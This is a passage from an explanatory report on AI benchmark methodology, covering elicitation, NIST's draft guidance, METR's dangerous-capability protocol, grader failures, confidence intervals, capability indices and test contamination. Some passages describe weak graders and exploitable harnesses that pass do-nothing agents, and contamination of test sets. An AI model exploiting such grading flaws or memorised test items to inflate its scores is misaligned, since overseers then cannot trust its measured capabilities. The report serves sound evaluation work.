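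The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each item on any one try, and each try is independent. With five tries per item, its expected score depends on the rule for combining them:

- Its average over all tries is 30%.
- If one success in five is enough, its score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.
- If most of the five tries must succeed, its score is 16%.
- If all five must succeed, its score is 0.3⁵, or 0.2%.

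The rules for counting refusals and crashes also affect scores, as the rule on refusals did for Claude Opus 5.5 on Humanity's First Exam. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 items correctly and 35 incorrectly, and the software crashes on the other five. Its score is 60% if crashes count as wrong and 63.2% if they are excluded, and could reach 65% if the evaluator runs those items again. Excluding crashes is reasonable if the laboratory's equipment failed, but much less so if the model caused them, for instance by writing a program that used up all the memory.

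### Identical conditions or best effort

A comparison can be unfair even when every model gets the same prompt, tools and budget, because the evaluator's prompt may suit one model better than another. A low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the prompt failed to bring it out.

The alternative is best-effort elicitation, in which evaluators adjust the prompt and settings for each model to get the best performance they can. Suppose that with a shared prompt, model A scores 70% and model B scores 62%. After a week's work on each, A scores 72% and B scores 75%. A company that plans to use a model with little tuning should probably choose A. A government that wants to know what a determined attacker could get B to do needs the 75% figure, because the 62% would understate the danger.

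However, the 75% reflects both the model and one team's week of work. A more skilled team might have reached 80%. A developer that spends a month on its own model and a day on a rival's can also score higher without breaking any rule.

The network answers this by separating how outputs are scored from how they are generated. Evaluators should always hold the scoring criteria, rubrics and graders constant, since otherwise they are partly comparing graders. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings depends on what they want to learn. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) reports that the network's members agree on this principle. An evaluation should realistically estimate either the model's best performance or its expected performance in real use, depending on the objective.

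This is sensible advice for an evaluator with one client and one question. A public leaderboard has readers with different questions, so its organisers cannot simply fit the conditions to one purpose. Fixed scoring does not guarantee equal treatment. If a grading model gives higher scores to answers in the style of its own family, using it for every model makes the bias consistent but does not remove it.

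Best-effort elicitation also creates a risk of overfitting, where the evaluator finds a prompt that works on these particular items and not on others like them. The network suggests splitting the items into three separate sets:

1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, for trying things out by hand.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for improving prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically the remaining 20–30%, which evaluators leave alone until the tuning is over and use only for the reported score.

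Splitting a benchmark makes the reported results less precise. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a team that reports results on a quarter of a benchmark has about twice the standard error of a team that uses all of it. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb because the absolute size of the sets matters most, and a team with a very large benchmark can reserve a smaller share of it for tuning.

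Evaluators should also record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why, so that readers can judge whether a model had a fair test. The network also considers it best practice for evaluators to preregister their experiments, meaning that they write them down and approve them before starting work on the model. Without preregistration, a team can try ten reasonable set-ups and report only the one with the most convenient result.

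A public benchmark could report a fixed track and an open track side by side instead of choosing between them. MLPerf, a family of tests of computing speed, has similar closed and open divisions. In the invented example, A would score 70% on the fixed track and 72% on the open track, and B would score 62% and 75%. Comparing the two tracks shows that B depends much more on preparation. The benchmark would also need to report the staff time and computing used to reach each open score, because a 13-point gain from an afternoon's work means something different from the same gain after three months.

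The main drawback is cost. Third-party evaluators often have little money, and the network leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice. Developers would also tend to advertise whichever score was higher. Even so, two scores with stated conditions are better than the current mixture, in which the same table may list one developer's tuned result and another's default result.

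### NIST's draft guidance

The US guidance on these choices is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. It is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. It divides benchmark evaluation into three stages.

The first stage is to define the objective and select benchmarks. Evaluators state what they want to measure and how people will use the results, then record whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or is a proxy for it (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for structured, verifiable tasks that stay stable over time, and less suitable for subjective tasks or those that involve people. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model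 gives good career advice may learn at this stage that a benchmark is unsuitable.

The second stage is implementing and running the evaluation. NIST gives four principles for designing the protocol: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation (its term for elicitation). These principles conflict. Tuning each model separately improves optimisation but makes the results less comparable, and higher reasoning effort can raise both the score and the cost. NIST therefore advises evaluators to document their settings and test how much they affect the results. Smith adds that NIST treats the decision about web access as particularly consequential. The rest of this stage covers tracking results and finding bugs.

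In the third stage, evaluators analyse and report the results. NIST asks them to quantify the uncertainty that comes from randomness in a model's answers and from the choice of items. It also cautions that the analysis may not account for the prompt format or the test environment. A result of "70%, plus or minus 3" may therefore be precise for one prompt but a poor guide to the model's performance on others. Evaluators should consider reporting item-level results along with totals, and should not claim more than the test supports. NIST lists the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

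The Princeton researchers support this structure in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, but they want more repetition. NIST's draft presents the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers, who ran every task five times, argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement because an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably.

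NIST does not appear to have finalised the guidance by early December 2026. Comments closed on 31 March, and the international network still cited the initial public draft in July. In November, NIST published a draft on another kind of test, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. It covers measuring uplift, or how much an AI system improves what its users can do. A laboratory that claims to follow AI 800-2 should say which version it means, since a final text could change the practices.

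### METR's example protocol

The network's guidance does not cover agents in depth and refers evaluators to several other documents, including METR's example protocol. METR published it in March 2024 as version 0.1 and listed many of its weaknesses. The protocol is old for this field but still useful as an example because it gives actual procedures and numbers. It is meant to measure whether an AI system could carry out harmful tasks without human help. METR wanted a small team to be able to complete it in about a month for a few million dollars.

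The team first improves the model's performance on a set of development tasks by adjusting prompts and scaffolds and by training the model further. It then runs the resulting agent on separate test tasks, scores each run and combines the scores. The team can start with METR's public tasks for development and its unpublished tasks for the test.

METR sets the computing budget for each task at no less than twice the cost of the human labour required. If a task takes a person eight hours at $100 an hour, the agent gets at least $1,600 of computing. This makes it less likely that an agent fails only because its budget ran out. It also makes the score depend on an estimate of how long people take, so an outsider needs that estimate to check the result.

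The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that its model is below a danger threshold, but after one run of every task the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold. The developer can either keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold or treat the model as above the threshold. A developer that keeps testing until the result is favourable is more likely to get that result by luck, so METR requires a statistical correction for early stopping.

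Under METR's standard, elicitation is sufficient if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the model's performance on the test tasks. Applying this standard takes judgement, which METR wanted to rely on as little as possible, but an outside team can challenge METR's conclusion by making a quick improvement and showing the new score. A vaguer standard such as "reasonable effort" would be much harder to challenge.

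METR also asks someone to read the transcript of every run that fell short of the maximum score and work out why. If the cause was a bug in the task, the scoring or the scaffold, the failure is weak evidence about the model. The team then checks that the overall pattern of results makes sense, for example that the agent does better on easier tasks.

To combine the results, METR groups tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each level covers times four times as long as the one before, up to 256 hours. If s₀ to s₆ are the average success rates at each level, then:

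L = s₀ + s₁ + … + s₆

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds on all level 0 tasks and on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at the next four levels. L is then 3.34 and H, the time horizon, is 1.7 hours. Because METR averages within each level first, adding a hundred easy tasks would not by itself raise an agent's score.

The formula makes H very sensitive to elicitation. Adding 0.5 to L doubles H, since 4^0.5 is 2. If a better scaffold raised this agent's success rate by ten percentage points at each of the five hardest levels, its horizon would rise from 1.7 to 3.4 hours with no change to the model. METR acknowledges that nobody had tested the metric empirically and that human working time is not a great measure of how hard a task is for a model.

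### How graders work and fail

An exact-match grader compares the model's answer with the key, character by character. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it may reject "1,000" when the key has "1000". Evaluators can reduce such errors by specifying an answer format, although the test then partly measures whether the model follows formatting instructions. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem, but few real tasks provide a list of possible answers.

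A grading program can check things that a fixed answer key cannot. In a coding benchmark, it runs the model's code against a set of tests, so any correct solution can pass, however the model wrote it. In a benchmark for customer service agents, it may compare the final state of a database with the state that the task required. The program will pass wrong solutions if its checks cover too little, and fail correct ones if its checks require details that the task didn't specify.

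Evaluators use model graders when a task, such as a legal summary, has too many acceptable answers for an answer key or a program to check. The grader receives the answer and usually a rubric, which lists the criteria for each mark. The network asks evaluators to compare the grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample. The sample should include both answers the grader passed and answers it failed. The network also suggests using several graders or rubrics and measuring how well the marks agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than a human check, because models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

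A technique called prediction-powered inference uses the human sample to correct the total. In its basic form:

corrected score = grader's average on all answers + (human average − grader's average) on the sample

Suppose a grader passes 70% of 1,000 answers. People mark a random 100 of them and pass 62, while the grader passed 72 of the same 100. The corrected score is 70 + (62 − 72), or 60%. If the grader mostly agrees with people, this estimate is more precise than the 100 human marks alone. The correction assumes that the human marks are right, which is doubtful for a contested concept such as harmfulness.

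Agent benchmarks have had some of the worst grading errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined widely used ones and found flaws in both the tasks and the grading. SWE-bench Verified had too few tests for some problems, so incorrect fixes could pass. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, a model grader accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey when the right answer was 63 minutes.

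In τ-bench, an agent handles customer requests. Some customers ask for things the company's rules forbid, and in those cases the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that gave only empty replies also left the database unchanged, so the grader passed it on 38% of the airline tasks. A real agent that scored 40% on them would have looked moderately capable, though it did only two percentage points better than an agent that did nothing.

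Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that such flaws can make a benchmark's estimate of performance wrong by up to 100% in relative terms. With an error that large, an agent that completes 20% of the tasks could appear to complete 40%. They also wrote a checklist for benchmark makers. When they applied it to CVE-Bench, in which agents try to exploit known security flaws in web applications, the overestimate of performance fell by 33%.

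Later work suggests these were not isolated mistakes. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) reports that audits frequently find incomplete checks and exploitable harnesses in widely used agent benchmarks. It recommends trying out rubrics with human judges and running control submissions, whose correct score the benchmark's makers know in advance. The simplest control is a do-nothing agent, which would have exposed the fault in τ-bench within about an hour. A known correct solution is equally useful, since it should get full marks.

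Grading errors distort some measures more than others. The Princeton researchers asked agents how confident they were and compared their answers with how often they succeeded. An agent that solves a task and says it is confident will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers used only a verified subset of τ-bench tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

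### What shared harnesses standardise

Laboratories can avoid many accidental differences by using the same harness. Three widely used harnesses, which standardise different things, are LM Evaluation Harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI; HELM, from Stanford University; and Inspect, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute.

| Harness | What it standardises | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
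| LM Evaluation Harness | For each task, a default prompt, a way of extracting answers and a metric, with a version number | How to run the model, whether to use its own chat format, and any changes to the defaults |
| HELM | Prompts, settings and metrics across many tasks, with common conditions for the models on its leaderboards | Whether a different prompt would suit a particular model better |
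| Inspect | The way evaluators connect items, a scaffold and a grader, and how the software handles errors and keeps logs | Most of the substance, including the scaffold, budget, number of attempts and grading model, unless a ready-made evaluation sets them |

HELM is closest to a fixed track. Inspect suits an open track, because evaluators can change one part, such as the scaffold, and keep the rest. Readers therefore learn little about the test conditions from a report that a team "used Inspect".

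Naming both the benchmark and the harness may still not be enough. In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, investigated why published MMLU scores disagreed. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% in HELM, 63.6% in the benchmark's original code and 48.8% in LM Evaluation Harness. The first two judged the model by the answer letter it favoured, while LM Evaluation Harness compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each answer. EleutherAI later changed the harness's method, so two laboratories using it a few months apart could have got very different scores for the same model. This is why the network asks evaluators to record the exact version of their code along with the model, provider and settings.

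Open code also lets outsiders find such differences, as Hugging Face did. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) argues that sharing tasks, environments and tools makes evaluations more comparable and gives their builders more time to check that the results are valid. But laboratories that use the same software also share its bugs, so their scores can match and all be wrong. A second implementation, written independently by following the published specification, is a better test of whether that specification is complete.

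## Turning item results into scores and comparisons

Even with identical software and settings, a model's score would change if the benchmark's makers had picked different items of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of this change. For a test of n independent items on which a model gets a share p right, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose model A gets 80% of 500 items right. Its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.5 points, on either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%. The evaluator can claim that A would probably score in this range on a very large set of similar items under the same test conditions.

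### Comparing two models

Model B gets 83% of the same 500 items right. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), and the 95% interval for B's lead is 3 ± 4.8 points, or −1.8 to +7.8. Because this range includes zero, the evaluator couldn't claim that B is better.

But the models answered the same items, and models tend to find the same items hard. A paired comparison uses this by taking the difference between the models on each item, so that much of the luck in the choice of items cancels out. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula, where r is the correlation between the two models' item scores:

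SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

| Item correlation | Items only A gets right | Items only B gets right | 95% interval for B's lead | Items needed to detect a 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 68 | 83 | 3 ± 4.8 | about 2,630 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 45 | 3 ± 3.4 | about 1,320 |
| 0.7 | 15 | 30 | 3 ± 2.6 | about 790 |

With a correlation of 0.7, the evaluator can claim that B is better on items of this kind, though its lead may be under half a point. With a correlation of 0.5, the result favours B but is also compatible with no difference. This is not evidence that the models are equally good.

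It is also a mistake to judge the difference between the models by whether their separate intervals overlap. A's runs from 76.5% to 83.5% and B's from 79.7% to 86.3%. These overlap a lot, yet at a correlation of 0.7 the difference is statistically significant.

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Wang, a researcher at Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. This suggests that a realistic correlation for two models with similar standard errors is about 0.5. A three-point lead on 500 items, with one answer per item, is therefore usually too small to establish which model is better.

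Evaluators can often improve precision without writing more items by averaging several answers per item. This reduces the noise from randomness in the models' answers, which Wang found typically adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of items does. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 problems, two models that score around 50% must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable in an unpaired comparison, by 8 points in a paired one, and by 2 to 4 points in a paired one with averaging.

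Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the randomness in a model's answers. A model with a 60% chance of solving one item and a 40% chance of solving another might always solve the first and always fail the second at temperature zero. The answers are then more repeatable, but the model's expected scores differ more between items, and averaging repeated answers to each item cannot remove that variation.

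The error in a paired comparison depends on both models, so a single error bar beside each name on a leaderboard cannot support every comparison. Wang therefore asks leaderboard maintainers to release results for each question, so that anyone can calculate the error for any pair. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can do this with decades-old methods. Some false differences are still likely on a long leaderboard. Eighteen equally good models form 153 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly find a difference in about eight of them.

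### How many items a test needs

The last column of the table comes from a power calculation, which finds the number of items needed to have a good chance of detecting a real gap. With a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, it is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/d²

Here d is the gap and v is the variance of the item-by-item difference between the models. Because the formula divides by d², detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items. In Miller's example, a three-point gap requires 969 items, and Miller suggests new tests should have at least 1,000. With 500 items and a correlation of 0.7, an evaluator would detect a true three-point gap only about 60% of the time.

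Many specialist benchmarks are far smaller. MLE-bench, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) mention in *Position*, has 75 machine learning competitions. On tests this small, the standard formula for the interval is unreliable. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has a standard error of zero, which would mean its true ability is known exactly. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better near 0% and 100%. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

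### Items that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that items are independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions about it wrong. Miller calculated that an Anthropic model's standard error on DROP was 0.44 points if the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages (a clustered standard error).

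The design effect is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of a score. If each group has m items, and items in the same group have a correlation of ρ, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each of its school mathematics templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored one small mathematics model on them. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. Results within a template had a correlation of about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for the ten-template draws, so those 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. An ordinary 95% interval contained the right score only 51% of the time.

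Groups sometimes matter less than this. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from 12 software repositories, and Qiu found that tasks from the same repository were only weakly correlated. Forty tasks from two repositories still gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

Statisticians usually handle clustering by resampling whole groups from the results, but this fails when there are very few groups. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, Qiu's resampled intervals never contained the right score, because the variation between repositories can't be estimated from only one. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other systems' published results on the same tasks. Ten earlier submissions were enough to plan the evaluation of a typical new one, and three worked nearly as well. This method requires evaluators to publish item-level results.

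Ignoring groups is one of several reasons published error bars may be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small. If this applied to model A, its ±3.5 points should be between ±5.8 and ±8.8.

### These items, or items like them

An evaluator may want to know how a model performs on a particular set of items, or how it would perform on the wider class those items represent. In February 2026, NIST published a statistical guide to this distinction, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues. The guide calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential items similar to those in the set "generalized accuracy".

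Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy can have the same estimate but very different uncertainty. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 400 of 500 items right. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no margin of error. Its generalised accuracy is 80% ± 3.5 points, because another 500 items might have been easier or harder for it.

To estimate generalised accuracy, Keller and colleagues use a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, where P is the chance of a correct answer:

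log(P/(1 − P)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the item

The method is "mixed" because it estimates each AI model's ability as a fixed number but treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a distribution, often a bell curve. Once evaluators know the spread of that distribution, they can estimate how an AI model would do on new items drawn from it.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite (several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guide, describes the GPQA-Diamond results. The usual formula gave needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy because it counted differences between items as error. The formula's intervals were valid for generalised accuracy, but running more trials per item narrowed them, and the GLMM gave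 even narrower intervals with similar estimates.

Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The developer of the higher-scoring model could truthfully say that it beat the other on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it was better at science questions of that kind.

The method also separates variation between items from variation between repeated answers to the same item. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading simple tables and spotting logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to the same item were more consistent than on the fallacy task, but their performance varied more between items. Extra trials would therefore help more on the fallacy task, and extra items would help more on the table task.

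The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions, but no formula can make an unrepresentative set of items representative. On Humanity's First Exam, for example, generalised accuracy means accuracy on other items that some model got wrong.

### Average accuracy and reliability

An average score of 90% can describe a model that always solves nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, or one that solves each task on 90% of attempts. The first model is easier to manage because its failures are predictable.

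The five best models on Humanity's First Exam got 96% to 98% of items right on a single try. They averaged 86% on the test's strict measure, which requires four correct answers to each of four similar items.

The size of the drop suggests that most of the best models' errors are repeatable. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). If it always failed the same 3% of items, with no two in the same family, it would get 88% of families right. The average of 86% is much closer to the second figure.

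GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest example. On an average item, it had a 97.9% chance of at least one correct answer in four tries and a 97.5% chance of four correct answers. It is therefore very consistent, and its remaining errors are mostly on items it gets wrong every time. Weaker models are less consistent. Across all 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on the strict measure to items that a model never got right in six tries, and half to items that it got right only sometimes. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer can help with items it sometimes gets right, but not with those it always gets wrong.

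The strict score also depends on arbitrary choices. The same models would have scored lower if families had eight items instead of four. The strict score is less precise than the average, partly because one bad item can fail a whole family. Astra's margin of error is ±1.5 points on a single try and ±4.3 on the strict score.

The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* uses a broader definition of reliability, with four parts:

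- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes with rewording, changes in its environment and technical faults.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety is how much harm its failures cause.

Humanity's First Exam covers consistency and a small part of robustness. Safety needs a separate score because an average counts a deleted database the same as a badly formatted answer. The required level of reliability also depends on the use. The researchers say that 90% accuracy may be adequate when a person checks the work but inadequate when an agent acts alone.

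A Princeton study of AI agents found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability barely improved. This may not hold for newer models. On the strict measure of Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. However, the exam uses short questions, while the Princeton study tested agents on longer tasks.

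### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Few models take all the same tests, and new models soon find old tests too easy. To compare models that took different tests, evaluators need to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of the items. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, does this with the simple GLMM equation in another form:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

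A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and 88% if it is two units above.

Suppose every item on test X has difficulty 0. Model A scores 50% on X, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 73% on X, so its ability is 1. B also scores 50% on test Y, so Y's items have difficulty 1. Model C takes only Y and scores 73%, so its ability is 2, and it should score 88% on X. B's two results put A and C on the same scale, although A and C never took the same test. The same method can put results from old and new versions of a benchmark on one scale.

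The Rasch model assumes that all items measure a single ability, that they separate strong models from weak ones equally well, and that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known. Real data may not satisfy these assumptions. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, and found evidence that answers to different items were still related once ability and difficulty were accounted for.

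The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, extends this approach to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 of them. Each benchmark takes the place of an item and also gets a slope s, which controls how sharply it separates models:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^−s(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks that have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

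Epoch AI calculates the index in four steps:

1. It collects scores from its own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports.
2. It keeps the models that have at least four scores between 10% and 90%.
3. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a 90% interval for each model's capability.
4. It stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

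The collected scores have many gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Two findings reasonably support summarising these results in one number. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, only a little lower than the 0.79 within categories. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates predicted METR's time horizons well (R² = 0.85). This makes the index useful for following broad progress over several years.

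A single capability score is much less useful for choosing a model for a particular job. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities and say they used one for simplicity. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the main dimension accounts for only about half of the variance in scores. A weaker second dimension distinguishes models that are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, a profile typical of the Claude models of the time. Two models can therefore have the same ECI even if one is much better at reading charts.

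The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The index uses each benchmark's total score rather than its item results, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. Some of the outside scores come from different scaffolds, so a model's apparent capability may partly reflect its test conditions. The index also does not measure consistency, so an erratic model and a dependable one with the same average scores would get the same ECI.

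Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a ten-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the size of these steps, as they do for IQ. A model's ECI can also shift when Epoch AI adds results for other models. A regulator that set a legal threshold at a given ECI would therefore have to freeze the data and the method, because otherwise an unchanged model could cross the threshold.

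### What to fix before the test

The case for preregistering the test conditions applies equally to the analysis. A protocol should fix at least four things in advance.

**The primary score.** On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.1 Sol is ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on a single try (96.1% to 95.6%) but behind it on the strict measure (79.1% to 80.5%). Both gaps are well within the margins of error, but either developer could advertise a lead. The protocol should specify which score determines the ranking, how many answers per item that score uses, and whether it describes only these items or the wider class of items.

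The protocol should state the formula for its confidence intervals, the confidence level and the groups that items belong to, and it should require paired comparisons between models. None of this corrects for a developer that submits many versions and reports the best.

**The rule for ties.** A good rule sets a margin for differences too small to matter, say two points, and calls two models equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies within it. If the interval includes zero but extends beyond the margin, the result is undecided. On 500 items with an interval of ±3.4 points, no pair of models could qualify as equivalent, so the organisers would need a larger test. A simpler rule declares a tie whenever the interval includes zero, but then almost all models tie on a small test, and A can tie with B and B with C even when C clearly beats A.

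Whether a model passes a threshold can depend on how the protocol treats uncertainty. Suppose a buyer requires 80% and model B scores 83% on 500 items. B passes if only the score counts, or if the one-sided 95% lower limit, which is 80.2%, must be above 80%. It fails if the whole two-sided 95% interval must be above 80%, because that interval starts at 79.7%. For a dangerous ability, an uncertain result should count as a failure, as it does under METR's protocol unless further runs resolve it. To claim with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 independent trials, even if none of them fail.

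## Keeping test items unseen while keeping the test open to scrutiny

These intervals do not account for a model having already seen the test. Suppose a model would get 70% of 500 items right without memorisation, but it has memorised the answers to 50 of them. It will score about 73%, and the error bar will not reflect the three points added by memorisation. Organisers can prevent this by hiding the items, but that limits outside scrutiny, so most designs compromise on who sees the items and when.

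### How contamination happens and how auditors detect it

Test items reach training data through benchmark files on the web, papers that quote them and forums where people discuss the answers. Developers can filter out exact copies, but translations and paraphrases are harder to catch. Running the test can also expose its items, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet sends every question through the developer's servers. Keeping the questions secret then depends on the developer's promise not to store them.

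The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words from the test. Outsiders can rarely do this because, as *Benchmarking is Broken* points out, such audits depend on knowing at least part of the training data. They can look for signs of memory in the model's behaviour instead. One method uses the order of the items. A benchmark file lists its items in an arbitrary order, and a model that has never seen the file should find that order no more likely than any other. The auditor calculates the probability that the model assigns to the items in the published order, and then does the same for m random orders. If k of these are at least as likely as the published order, then:

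p = (k + 1)/(m + 1)

If a model assigns a higher probability to the test items in their published order than in any of 99 random orders, p is 0.01. This is good evidence of contamination, but the auditor needs the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. The method also misses items that appeared separately in the model's training data.

Another method is to give the model the start of an item and see whether it can continue. Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of competition problems. From that part alone, the model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right final answer for 53.6%. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed only 3.8%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems in a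 set that came out after Qwen2.5.

The result on newer problems makes it unlikely that competition problems are simply predictable. It does not show how much of the model's normal score on MATH-500 comes from memorization, because a model may have memorized a problem it could also have solved. A negative result would be less informative, since a model trained on paraphrases might reproduce the answers without being able to recite any item.

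### A public practice set and a hidden test set

AILuminate is a benchmark that measures how often chatbots respond unsafely to dangerous requests. It comes from MLCommons, the industry consortium behind MLPerf. The first version, from December 2024, has about 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. Half of the prompts are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. It also denies developers access to the grading models used for official results.

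When an organiser releases some prompts for practice and hides the rest, outsiders can read the practice prompts and judge whether they are realistic and cover each hazard properly. Outsiders can learn something about the hidden prompts this way only if both sets come from the same pool, so the organiser should publish how it split them.

Comparing scores on the two halves can also reveal overfitting. Suppose a chatbot responds unsafely to 2% of 12,000 practice prompts and 3% of 12,000 hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to luck. If the prompts were split at random, the developer has probably tuned the chatbot to the practice set. This check is much weaker on a small test. Humanity's First Exam has only 112 public items, so for a model that scores about 95%, the difference between the two sets has a margin of error of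 at least ±4.5 points.

This comparison would not catch a developer that logged the hidden prompts during an official test and trained its next model on them, because that model's score on the hidden set would rise too.

### Sequestered testing at NIST

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to test models on data that their developers never see. It has two kinds of participant, data providers and model providers, and NIST (2026) describes their roles in a road map. The process works roughly as follows:

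1. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that is inaccessible to others, and a meaningful task to perform on it.
2. NIST publishes a test plan, which includes the metric.
3. A model provider accepts the participation agreement and submits a model that works with NIST's software interface.
4. NIST tests the models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.
5. NIST publishes each eligible model's name and scores, along with the dataset, task, metric and uncertainty.

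NIST promises to protect both the data and the models in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but not secret material. Data providers learn how leading models handle their problem without running a test themselves, and model providers see how their models compare with rivals' on the same data.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests so far. In all of them, the model receives text and images and replies in text.

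| Test | Why it matters | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Tuning these tiny electronic devices still takes experts a lot of trial and error | 641 | Mean squared error |
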